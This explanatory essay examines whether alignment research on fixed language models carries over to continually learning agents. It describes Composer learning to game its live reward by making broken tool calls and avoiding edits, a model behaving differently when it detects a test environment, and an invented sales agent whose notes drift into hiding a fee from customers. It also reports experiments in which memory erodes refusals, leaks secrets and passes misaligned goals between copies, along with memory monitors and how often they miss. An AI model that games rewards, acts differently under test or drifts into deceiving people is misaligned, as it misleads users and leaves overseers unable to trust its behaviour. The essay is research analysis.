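# Will alignment research on fixed AI models carry over to systems that keep learning?

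## What fixed-model research is, and why learning systems put it in question

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act on the aims and values their developers intend. Most experiments in the field use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of these models are fixed, meaning that their internal settings stop changing once a company releases them. A learning system keeps changing while people use it, and the changes last. Companies have good commercial reasons to want learning systems, because a fixed model cannot learn a customer's way of working and will repeat a mistake however often someone corrects it. Researchers disagree about how many of their findings from fixed models will apply to systems that learn.

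### From training to release

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Developers set the weights by gradient descent. They run the model on an example, measure its error, calculate which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and adjust each weight slightly in that direction. They repeat this an enormous number of times.

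Stephanie Chan's talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025, updated February 2026) describes the standard training pipeline. First, in pretraining, the model is trained to predict text from a large part of the internet, and it learns grammar, facts and how to imitate many kinds of writer. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that behaves as its developer wants. This includes fine-tuning, which is further gradient training on new data such as example conversations, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring process rates them, and gradient descent makes the highly rated kind more likely. The ratings can come from people, from another AI model that applies written principles, or from an automatic check such as whether a program runs.

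At the end of training, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sums up the life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and points out that the freezing step is easy to overlook. The developer's staff and outside testers examine the frozen checkpoint. The developer publishes the results in a document called a model card or system card, then releases the same checkpoint to users. Their conversations with the model don't change its weights. The developer may collect feedback and train a new version, but it tests that version too before releasing it.

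### What researchers do with a fixed model

Much alignment research consists of behavioural tests. Testers put a model into situations where it could lie, help with a crime or resist correction, and record what it does. Automated tools such as Petri can test one model in thousands of scenarios. Government institutes run similar tests for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help towards a biological weapon. These test reports are useful to the public only if the model people later use is the one that was tested.

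Interpretability researchers look inside the model instead. They often use probes, small classifiers trained to read a property such as deception from the model's internal activity. To detect deception, a researcher records that activity while the model makes honest and dishonest statements, fits a classifier to separate the two, and runs it on new conversations. Chan notes that probes perform about as well as classifiers built from whole language models, with a fraction of the computation. But a researcher fits a probe to one set of weights. If later training changes how the model represents deception, the probe may keep giving readings that no longer show whether the model is being deceptive.

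Some researchers deliberately build misaligned models, called model organisms after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. They train a flaw, such as a hidden goal, into a model and then check whether a detection technique finds it or a repair removes it. How well the results apply to released models depends on how closely the test model resembles them, and that resemblance is easier to argue for when neither is changing.

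Character training tries to give a model stable traits and values, often from a written description such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Developers do this late in training so that little comes afterwards to undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post in a series on learning agents, calls this the "last-mover advantage" of safety work. Data filtering also depends on this advantage. If a developer leaves dangerous material out of pretraining, the omission protects people only as long as the model cannot study that material after release.

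### Continual learning and its kinds

In continual learning, a system acquires lasting knowledge or skills during use. Systems mostly either do this or don't, but some do it better than others, depending on how constantly they update, how much they learn from each experience, and how much of their earlier ability they keep.

Neural networks tend to lose old skills while learning new ones, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Accounts differ on how serious it still is. Chan considers it a smaller problem than it used to be, because large models have more capacity and their skills interfere with each other less. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn*, however, mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. The severity of forgetting matters for safety because a model's learned habit of refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else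 it has learned. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that no barrier separates that habit from the rest.

Lasting changes can enter an AI system in five places:

- the weights, through further training on what happened during use;
- the context window, which is the text a model can take in at one time, and which may hold a long record of earlier attempts;
- memory stores outside the model, holding either written notes or saved pieces of the model's internal activity;
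- the scaffold, meaning the surrounding program that calls the model, divides up its tasks and decides when it should plan;
- tools, which some agents can now write for themselves and keep.

The Oxford group reserves the term continual learning for learning that changes a model's weights, because someone can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That difference is real, but both are kinds of learning. An agent that starts work by reading a month of its own notes can act quite unlike the same agent without notes, and the testers probably tested it without them.

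*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* sorts learning systems by properties that cut across this list. Updates are bounded if the system cannot move arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that testers examined, and unbounded otherwise. They are legible if people can read what the system has learned, as with text notes, and inscrutable otherwise. Memories can also belong to one copy of the model or be shared by many, in which case a bad lesson learned by one copy reaches the others. All of these properties are matters of degree. The post rates every risk it discusses as much more severe when updates are unbounded and inscrutable, because then nobody can detect a change of values by reading a file, or remove the memories once behaviour has strayed too far.

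Where a system stores what it learns does not by itself determine whether people can understand it. Researchers may find ways to interpret some weight updates. Saved internal activity is unreadable even though the weights stay fixed, and a text memory can grow so long that no one will read all of it.

### What was in use by late 2026

Text-based memory was common by then. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (Samuel Knoche, 2026) describes the main kinds. Chat assistants summarise past conversations into a user profile, which the software inserts at the start of each new conversation. Coding agents load a file of standing instructions every session and can open folders of written skills when a task needs them. When a long job is about to overflow the context window, the software compresses hours of work into a summary of a few thousand tokens.

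Companies have since automated the note-taking. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and revises the agent's memory. Developers can let the revisions take effect automatically or review them first. OpenAI uses the same word for a method, first introduced in April 2025, that curates ChatGPT's memories in the background from a user's chat history. The results are at least partly legible to users, who can view a summary of what ChatGPT has recorded about them and correct single entries, The Decoder reports.

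Learning in the weights was much rarer, and Knoche wrote early in 2026 that no frontier model had it. The two designs Knoche found most promising, Google's Titans and its successor Hope, update some of their own weights as they read. Their largest versions trained from scratch had 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters respectively, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Giving each user a different copy of the weights would also raise costs, because providers save money by serving many users at once from one set. Knoche therefore expected the first applications to compute updates separately and share them among many users.

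The coding company Cursor has a product that roughly fits that description. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' responses into reward signals, and adjusts all the weights. It then evaluates the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. A round takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the method raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Cursor had earlier run a faster loop for Tab, its code-completion model, which took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and gather data for the next step.

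Composer falls between the two kinds of system. Each checkpoint passes tests before release and stays fixed while it serves users, as in the ordinary life cycle. But the cycle is now so short that a full safety audit would hardly fit within it. The updates are inscrutable, and every user shares them. It is less clear whether they are bounded. The tests guard against a version worse than the one before, but Jackson and colleagues mention no limit on how much the model may change over many acceptable versions.

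None of this is learning on the job the way a person does it. *Continual Learning Bench*, a 2026 benchmark covering six fields from software engineering to forecasting disease outbreaks, gives agents series of tasks that share a hidden structure, so a system that can learn should improve as it goes. The agents often read too much into their latest observations, and their results left plenty of room for improvement. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field still treats the problem largely as one of managing context. The podcaster Patel (2026) said of GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." As late as 24 November, Patel argued in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive as a result.

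### What safety researchers expect

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also reports a 2026 survey of AI safety researchers, with answers from nine of them, including staff of the evaluation group METR and the safety laboratory Redwood Research. The paper describes the survey as low-effort. Respondents could skip questions, and most of the forecasts received six or seven answers, so one changed answer would shift a result by about 15 percentage points.

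Five of seven respondents put the chance of widespread learning agents within three years below 50%, and three of those put it below 30%. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AIs will be learning agents. The survey defined transformative AI as systems able to do the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The two results are consistent if learning agents take more than three years to become widespread but are in use by the time transformative AI arrives. In that case, fixed-model research would be useful for some years before facing its hardest test on transformative systems, where the stakes are highest.

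The wording probably affected the answers. Two respondents took the survey's definition to require changes to the weights, which would exclude most of what companies had already released. Another gave 40% for widespread use but would have given about 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. On every forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers were 70 points apart. Well-known figures outside the survey also disagreed widely. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said in December 2025 that a satisfying solution to continual learning would probably come within the next year. Two months earlier, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had estimated that it would take about a decade to solve continual learning and fix the other shortcomings of AI agents.

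Eight of nine respondents expected learning agents built on language models to reflect on whether their goals are the right ones. Only three of seven expected early transformative agents of this kind to undergo significant goal drift as a result. One respondent was more pessimistic about whether anyone could know in advance, and compared the task to predicting human cultural evolution.

### The sceptics' case

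Knoche argues that developers shape a model's behaviour during training and search for failures before release on the assumption that the weights will then stay fixed. Once a model learns in its weights, the properties that testers established can drift through ordinary use. Knoche gives two reasons why this problem goes beyond a need for more testing. First, it is already hard to guarantee that a fixed function behaves safely on every input, and checking a function that rewrites itself has no clear end. Second, safety training attaches a behaviour to the model's present concept of harm, deception or a person. If learning shifts that concept, the model may fail to refuse a request because it no longer classes the request as harmful, even though nothing has weakened the refusal itself.

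Knoche concludes that many alignment techniques rely on fixed weights, and that nobody yet knows how many of them would still work on a model whose weights change. Chan goes further, arguing that when models become dynamic, "much of AI evaluation and alignment goes out the window", because so many techniques assume a static base model. Chan gives two examples. The tests behind a model card describe the model at release, and current methods are too expensive to run continually. Post-training by reinforcement learning is also massively expensive, which in Chan's view rules out repeating it. Cheaper tests would not solve the problem either, since a system that keeps learning during testing may learn to pass the tests.

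The reasoning has four steps: a safety result describes one state of a system; a learning system leaves that state; it moves far enough, or in such a direction, that the result stops being true; and establishing the result again each time is impractical. Hardly anyone contests the first two steps. The other two depend on facts about particular systems, some of which are available for Composer.

Cursor's five-hour rounds show that a company can afford to repeat reinforcement learning many times on a model in use, though each round is a small adjustment from user feedback, not the long post-training that Chan has in mind. Cursor also provides more direct evidence that learning in use can go wrong. At one stage, the training process threw out every example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, which is a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to avoid the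 penalty by making broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues caught this second habit through monitoring and changed the reward. Both habits came from live training rather than the original checkpoint, which supports the sceptics. However, engineers could see both using ordinary methods, and they fixed each by changing the training process.

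Neither sceptic thinks that all fixed-model research would fail to carry over. Chan lists some techniques that might still work, including classifiers and probes that run while a system is in use, and tests of whether it treats equivalent situations alike. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Chan cautions that these techniques have not yet been tried on continual learning and would probably not be enough. Chan also says the size of the problem depends on how many separate models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. Separate personal assistants for half the world's adults, each learning about its owner, would be far harder to check than one shared model updated daily.

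### Findings, methods and studied models

Alignment research produces findings, methods, and closely studied models, and some of these could carry over to learning systems better than others. Suppose a team studies a checkpoint, measures how often it deceives people in a certain test, and trains a probe that catches most of the deception. The measured rate is a finding about that particular model. The procedures for running the test and training the probe are methods, which another team can apply to another system. The checkpoint itself is a closely studied model, which a company may use as the starting point for a learning system.

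After half a year of learning, the measured rate could be wrong even if the test still works. The old probe might fail because it was fitted to the old weights, yet the same recipe might produce a good new probe in an afternoon. Or the system might keep most of the checkpoint's character, so that knowing the checkpoint remains a fair guide to what the system will do. The methods might also fail even if the character stays much the same, for example if the system has learned to recognise a test.

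Knoche's remarks on drift mainly concern findings, while Chan's point about expense concerns methods, because a test that can in principle be repeated is little help if no one can afford to run it. The value of the studied checkpoint depends on how learning changes it. Chan sees some room for hope here, suggesting that networks may hold some "beliefs" more deeply than others and change them less readily. If a system stores everything it learns in text files and leaves the model unchanged, the checkpoint stays intact, and the remaining question is how much the files can alter the model's behaviour.

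## When learning is stored in text and the model stays fixed

Alignment research carries over most easily to an agent that learns only by writing things down. If an agent can do much of its learning on the job through notes, summaries, files of written skills and a long context window, and the model reading them is the same one researchers studied before its release, then research on that model should still apply.

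### Learning by taking notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 post by HunterJay, makes a detailed case for the first premise. It supposes that nobody finds a good way to update a model's weights during use, and describes how a system could still learn on the job. In HunterJay's design, the agent keeps everything it encounters during a task in its context window, perhaps a dozen novels' worth of text. This is already feasible, since several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens (words or word fragments), and two million tokens is about 25 novels, according to the news site Transformer. When the task is finished, the agent writes short memories, such as a company's preference for communicating in German, which go into the context window of every later session. It also writes longer documentation, which stays on disk until a later session needs it.

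HunterJay concedes that coding agents already store what they learn as text and that it doesn't work very well yet. This is probably because good notes are hard to write. The model has to work out which of its information a fresh copy would lack and predict how that copy will interpret a few words out of context. Developers could train this skill by having a model finish a task and write notes, giving the notes to new copies facing other tasks, and rewarding the combined performance, minus a small penalty for length. HunterJay would make about 89% of the later tasks similar to the first and 10% unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes.

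The notes would take a while to fill the model's context window. Suppose the window holds one million tokens and the task at hand needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens of notes from each, it fills the other half in 50 days. If it keeps only 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts more than a year. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can compress the old notes and keep adding to them. In this scheme, the notes supply knowledge about one particular job, and general intelligence improves only when a new model arrives.

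The handover weakens the second premise a little, because the model that reads the notes stays fixed only between releases, and each new model starts with notes that a different model wrote.

### What notes may not be able to teach

Steven Byrnes doubts that notes could ever hold a whole new field of knowledge. In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines training a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks into its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

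To produce each token, the model passes information through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A model with none of these concepts in its weights would have to rebuild the whole chain for every token, and Byrnes thinks it would run out of layers. Writing notes to itself would not help, because on the next token the notes would be as unfamiliar as the textbook. A human student makes progress because reading changes the student's brain.

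One commenter replied that the model could write explanations tailored to itself, which its early layers could absorb quickly, leaving the later layers free to go further. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for finding explanations that work. The commenter also thought that automating AI research might not require learning this deep, since models already know so much from training. Byrnes, who acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment, relied on indirect evidence, including that mathematicians at the time apparently agreed that language models had not come up with useful new concepts.

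A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* raised a similar objection about skill, arguing that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but not how to play like the best humans, and that much professional expertise is just as hard to put into notes. HunterJay replied that Claude can learn a made-up game from written rules and would play better if it kept notes on its mistakes. Both claims can be true, since playing a new game passably takes far less skill than mastering chess.

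Notes are probably adequate for a customer's preferences, a company's procedures or the layout of a codebase. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* similarly concludes that readable, limited updates may be enough for most jobs, but that the hardest research may require changes to the weights, as Byrnes argues. So the first premise holds for a large share of office work but may not hold for the systems that worry safety researchers most.

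### The same weights with different notes

The conclusion can fail even if both premises are true. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that agents with lasting memory will gather new beliefs and behaviours, which may change their effective alignment. Herd thinks a learning agent still has a language model at its core, so aligning that model remains important, and behavioural tests and interpretability remain relevant. But present work probably leaves a gap, and Herd is unsure how hard it will be to close. It might be fairly easy if developers attend to an agent's goals early enough, or it might be practically impossible.

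*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's response y as a draw from π(y | x, r), where π is the model, x is the request and r is whatever the agent has retrieved from memory. Under the second premise, π stays fixed, but r changes with every task. Testers usually examine a model before release with little or nothing in r. If they find that the model rarely misleads people, that finding describes π only in the contexts they tried.

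Imagine that a company uses a well-tested, honest model to sell broadband contracts, which carry a setup fee. The company rewards the agent for sales. After each call the agent writes a note about what worked, and every weekend it condenses the notes. Over five months, the entry about the fee might develop like this:

- Week 1: "Customer worried about the setup fee. Signed after I explained the monthly saving."
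- Week 4: "Calls go better when the monthly saving comes before the fee."
- Week 9: "Raise the fee late and keep it brief."
- Week 15: "Don't bring up the fee unless the customer asks."
- Week 22: "If a customer asks about extra costs, return to the monthly price."

By week 22 the agent routinely deceives customers, though nobody told it to. Each entry in its notes is a fair summary of what raised sales, because some customers who hear about the fee early do not sign. The agent's weights have not changed, so the model will still pass the original honesty test if testers repeat it without the notes.

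*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares an agent that stores what it learns in text to people in sales or negotiation jobs, who often become better at manipulating others over time. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two processes that would contribute to such a change. Repeated summarising discards detail, so the stored lesson matches what happened less and less closely, and the agent reinforces a poor routine each time it follows that routine.

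### Experiments on agents that accumulate memory

The sales agent is invented, but Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents in similar situations in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave an agent a record of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that matched past successes but harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent only reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the record, none of the models gave an unsafe response.

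The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the 60% figure is evidence of what a bad memory can do, not of how often real agents acquire one. In another experiment, they let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated rounds and tested it on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This was a single simulated history, but it shows that a change can be sudden.

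Shao and colleagues also found that memory can weaken a model's refusals on topics that have little to do with the memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and summarized its experience as written strategies. The model refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context, so testing the model alone would have overstated how often the agent refuses. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself raised refusals to only 66.9%.

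Al-Tawaha and colleagues asked whether safety also declines when the memory is routine rather than designed to cause harm. They found that counting failures over time can mislead. When an agent handled a real Enron mailbox, its failures rose over the months, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore repeated a fixed test as the memory grew. They replayed a stream of routine messages, stopped every 200 messages, and gave the agent the same 40 requests without letting it store them. They counted a failure only if the agent answered unsafely with memory, the same model answered safely without it, and the unsafe content came from the memory.

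Failure rates mostly rose as the memory grew. On two simulated message streams, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar's office, memory designs that search widely through old records reached failure rates of about 30% to 50%. A design that favours recent messages often stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates are higher than an ordinary user would see because the researchers had selected requests that tended to cause trouble. Randomly chosen requests failed less often but showed the same upward trend. Shuffling the messages left most of the trend in place, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

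The same team tested agents that keep their notes in plain files, much as HunterJay proposes. As these agents accumulated routine notes, they became more likely to expose secrets such as passwords in all seven combinations of model and platform. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, which suggests that the underlying model still matters a lot.

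Stored preferences can also affect unrelated decisions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about cost, and then set them tasks unrelated to those traits. The agents chose worse settings for their tools 38% to 83% of the time with these memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones. The researchers refined their 105 scenarios to provoke this failure, so the rates come from a stress test.

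Most of these failures are leaks, misapplied preferences and bad habits. They show that findings about a fixed model can stop being true of an agent built on it, but they do not show an agent adopting new values. Two further arguments address whether an agent could do so.

### How reflection and shared notes could change values

Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for the process by which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. *Value systematization* compares this to how physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Utilitarians are the clearest human example. They start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, then come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others.

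Ngo describes an agent that systematizes its values as balancing simplicity against preserving the values it already has. An AI that values human morality and cooperation with other AIs might come to value benevolence in general, while one that values curiosity and access to tools might come to value power. Ngo thinks the outcome is hard to predict or detect. He also gives reasons to expect that AIs will systematize their values only to a limited extent. People rarely systematize their tastes outside morality, and AIs may do so less than people.

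The broadband agent might reach this point after the setup fee creates a conflict between its original aims of being honest with customers and being useful to its employer. On reflection, it might decide that both aims were really about keeping customers content. A customer who never thinks about the fee is content, so this new value would permit the deception that the aim of honesty ruled out.

Until recently, such reasoning had no lasting effect because it disappeared when the chat ended. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an agent with memory can save its conclusion and act on it in every later session. Most of the safety researchers in the 2026 survey expected this reflection to happen anyway, and developers may encourage it. Anthropic, for example, says in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will examine its core values and find that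 it endorses them.

Shared memory could spread such a conclusion from one copy of a model to many. Alex Mallen described this danger in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025). Unlike most values, one that involves gaining long-term influence gives an AI a particular reason to pass it on, because future copies that share it will help to achieve it. Even if only a few copies hold such a value at first, they have a motive to write notes that persuade the rest. Mallen considered many values of this kind dangerous, but he called the risk speculative and knew of no clear real example.

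In the comments under *The case for countermeasures*, a critic argued that text is a relatively safe place to store what a model learns. The critic's reasons were that notes are selected less strongly than weights are in reinforcement learning, and that notes that bring quick rewards should displace notes that encourage patient scheming. The critic also doubted that even a deliberate search would find a text memory that turns a current model into a schemer, because the fixed weights keep its character stable. Mallen replied that deployed AIs have more reason to think about the long term than AIs in training, because their projects continue and future copies can affect them.

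*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, October 2026) tested 11 models in 20 scenarios, each with two sessions. In the first session, a prompt gave the agent a misaligned outlook, but the agent lacked the means to act on it. In the second, the same model had an ordinary prompt, an unrelated task, the means to act, and whatever the first agent had left in memory. When the first session's prompt stated the harmful goal, the second agent carried it out in 58% of runs. When that prompt described only what the agent cared about, the rate was 18%. When the first agent had a neutral prompt, the second never pursued the goal.

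The two agents in each pair had identical weights, so this is direct evidence that unchanged weights do not guarantee unchanged goals. It supports the part of Mallen's argument about transmission and weakens the critic's claim that a model's fixed character will protect it. It doesn't show how the first agent would come to have bad values, since the researchers supplied them. It also doesn't show that the second agents became schemers in general, since the researchers tested only whether they took one specified action.

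The models' training still had some effect. Under the weaker prompt, agents passed on and carried out clearly harmful goals in 14% of runs, compared with 22% for goals that were merely undesirable. Das and colleagues then inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. In five of the eight cases where the memory grew substantially, the note kept nearly its full effect throughout. In two others, an agent in a later session examined the note, judged it suspicious and recorded that judgement. Changing the model does not reliably remove the problem either. In half of the model pairs they tested, a different successor acted on the inherited goal at least as often as the original model would have. HunterJay's handover between releases could therefore pass on bad notes along with useful ones.

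### Testing an agent that has months of memory

Developers could test the agent with a full memory before release. Mallen thinks they could construct an artificial memory as large as a real one, but would struggle to reproduce the history behind it. In a real deployment, an early note changes what the agent does, which changes what happens to the agent and what it writes next. Over months, this process also determines which notes remain. Running the whole process in advance could take as much work as the deployment itself.

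If Shao and colleagues had stopped their customer-service simulation at round 50, they would have reported a stable agent. Al-Tawaha and colleagues could test long histories by replaying fixed streams of messages, but the agent's replies don't affect later messages in such a stream. The broadband agent's notes got worse because its customers reacted to what it did. Developers could instead audit agents at intervals during use, but this is expensive, and Mallen notes that the auditing team may be busy with the next model.

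Readable memory partly makes up for this, because overseers can inspect an agent's recorded conclusions as well as its actions. A fixed model without memory has no such record. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines each request and the memories retrieved for it before the agent answers. It caught 97% of memory-induced failures in the medical practice and 98% in the registrar's office. Judging from their combined accuracy scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms, so a company would need a simple way to handle them, such as answering without the flagged memories. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that filters that look only at prompts and responses largely miss failures that originate in memory.

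Reading only the notes catches less. Das and colleagues had a model screen every note before storage, which cut the spread of explicit goals from 58% to 27% of runs. Screening worked much better on clearly harmful goals, where the rate fell from 48% to 14%, than on undesirable ones, where it fell from 68% to 40%. Notes containing these milder goals can pass for ordinary policies or lessons. "Raise the fee late and keep it brief" is the same sort of note, and a screener would have to know how customers understood the calls to see the problem. Removing the memory tool did not fully solve the problem either. Agents left their goals in ordinary files, and later agents acted on them in 11% of runs.

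Notes may also become harder to read. HunterJay proposes a penalty for length but acknowledges that it could push models towards very dense notes. Mallen warns that readable memory might put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

Because the weights stay fixed, the broadband company can also run the same honesty test with and without the notes. If only the agent with notes fails, the notes are the cause. Deleting them would bring back the model that testers originally examined, but the agent would lose everything useful it had learned in 22 weeks.

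## The argument that continual learning still runs on gradient descent

Unlike an agent that takes notes, a system that learns in its weights does not keep the studied model unchanged. Defenders of fixed-model research therefore point to something else that stays the same: the way the weights change. Their argument has three premises:

- systems that learn in their weights will do so by gradient descent;
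- alignment researchers have already studied what gradient descent does to trained models, because they fine-tune such models all the time;
- the same process gives similar results under similar conditions.

If all three premises are true, a model that learns during use is one whose fine-tuning never ends, and researchers already know a good deal about fine-tuning. The evidence supports the first two premises fairly well. The third is weaker because conditions during use can differ in important ways from those in a laboratory.

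### The rule and what surrounds it

The rule for gradient descent fits on one line:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t); data)

Here θ(t) is all the model's weights after t steps. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on the data. The gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight rises, so subtracting it from the weights lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

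Suppose a model has a single weight, now at 2, and a value of 5 would fit the data best. With a loss of (θ − 5)², the gradient is 2 × (2 − 5) = −6. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the weight from 2 to 2.6, and further steps bring it closer to 5. Then the data change, and the best value becomes 0. The same update rule now moves the weight towards 0, because the new loss contains no term for the old data.

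During use, the update rule can stay the same while almost everything else about training changes. Before release, a developer selects and shuffles the data, writes the objective, and stops when the results look good. During use, the data come from whatever customers do, in the order they do it. Users, including some who want the model to misbehave, partly determine the data, and so does the system, because its actions affect what it encounters next. The objective may be a proxy such as customer satisfaction, and nobody has fixed the number of steps in advance.

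### How Titans and Hope learn while they read

Google's Titans and Hope are the best-known designs for updating weights during use, and both rely on gradients. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) combines an attention mechanism that handles recent text, a small neural network that serves as long-term memory, and fixed parameters that hold knowledge about the task. Only the memory network's weights change as the model reads.

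For each token, fixed layers produce a key and a value, which are roughly a label and the content to file under it. The memory network, M, tries to produce the value when it receives the key, and its loss is the squared error, ‖M(k) − v‖². The gradient of this loss serves as a measure of surprise, since it is large when the new text differs from what the memory already holds. If η again stands for the step size, the update is:

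S(t) = β(t)S(t−1) − η(t)∇ℓ(M(t−1); x(t))

M(t) = (1 − α(t))M(t−1) + S(t)

The term S carries some of the recent surprise forward, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event. The forgetting gate, α, ranges from 0, which keeps the whole memory, to 1, which erases it. Behrouz and colleagues point out that this update is gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, both standard in ordinary training.

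The memory learns to recall what it has read, which is a different objective from behaving well. During its original training, the model learns how to choose α, β and η based on the incoming text, so nobody sets them by hand.

Hope, the architecture presented in *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), goes further by changing more of the model and more of the learning procedure. It replaces the frozen blocks that store most of a transformer's knowledge with a chain of blocks that update at different rates, some after a short stretch of text and others after a longer one. A slower block may still have information that a faster one has lost.

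*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test of this idea on a version of Meta's Llama 3. The model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from text in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, it forgot much of the Manchu when it was given Kalamang. With three levels of updating blocks, it did nearly as well as when it learned one language alone.

Hope also lets the layers that produce keys, values and step sizes learn during use. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) call the result a self-modifying architecture, which can optimize its own memory.

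So far, these designs are better evidence of where research is heading than of lasting learning. *Nested Learning* acknowledges that knowledge gained through this kind of updating is lost once the context is removed. *ATLAS* (2025), which presents another such memory, prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training" for the same reason. To make the learning last, someone would have to save the altered weights and reload them later. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that companies might pay for custom checkpoints of this kind, trained on their own code and documents. It also reports that Google's Jeff Dean has mentioned Titans as a possible part of future Gemini models. But *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent attempt to rebuild the system, found the original results hard to reproduce because Google had published no code and had left several design choices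 unclear.

### Live retraining in a product

Cursor's Composer is stronger evidence for the first premise, because its five-hour rounds of reinforcement learning make lasting changes to the weights. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor trains on live use because it can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully but not the programmer. Training on real sessions avoids the errors a simulated user would introduce.

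The difference between simulation and live use also weakens the third premise. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes distinguish a fake environment from a real one, and that in the fake one it tries tricks that might earn a better reward. A safety researcher who studies reinforcement learning only in simulation may therefore observe behaviour that differs from what the same training produces in live use.

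Composer's deliberately broken tool calls and its habit of avoiding risky edits both came from flaws in the live reward. Jackson and colleagues write that without a correction, the model's rate of editing would have dropped precipitously. They argue that reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas a real user who wanted working code will complain, and Cursor can then treat the hack as a bug report.

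This safeguard depends on users noticing the problem. A programmer soon sees that the requested edit is missing, but a customer who is never told about a setup fee can't complain about it until the bill arrives. Until then, training on customer reactions would reward the system for leaving the fee out.

### DeepMind's bet on the current paradigm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan explicitly makes the defenders' assumption that the current paradigm will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future.

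They define that paradigm very broadly, as using learning and search to turn growing amounts of computation and data into ability, with algorithms that make the process more efficient. It also includes the tools and surrounding programs that turn a model into an agent. Their examples of real alternatives are computer emulations of human minds and systems that make minimal use of learning. Titans, Hope and Composer would all count as part of the current paradigm.

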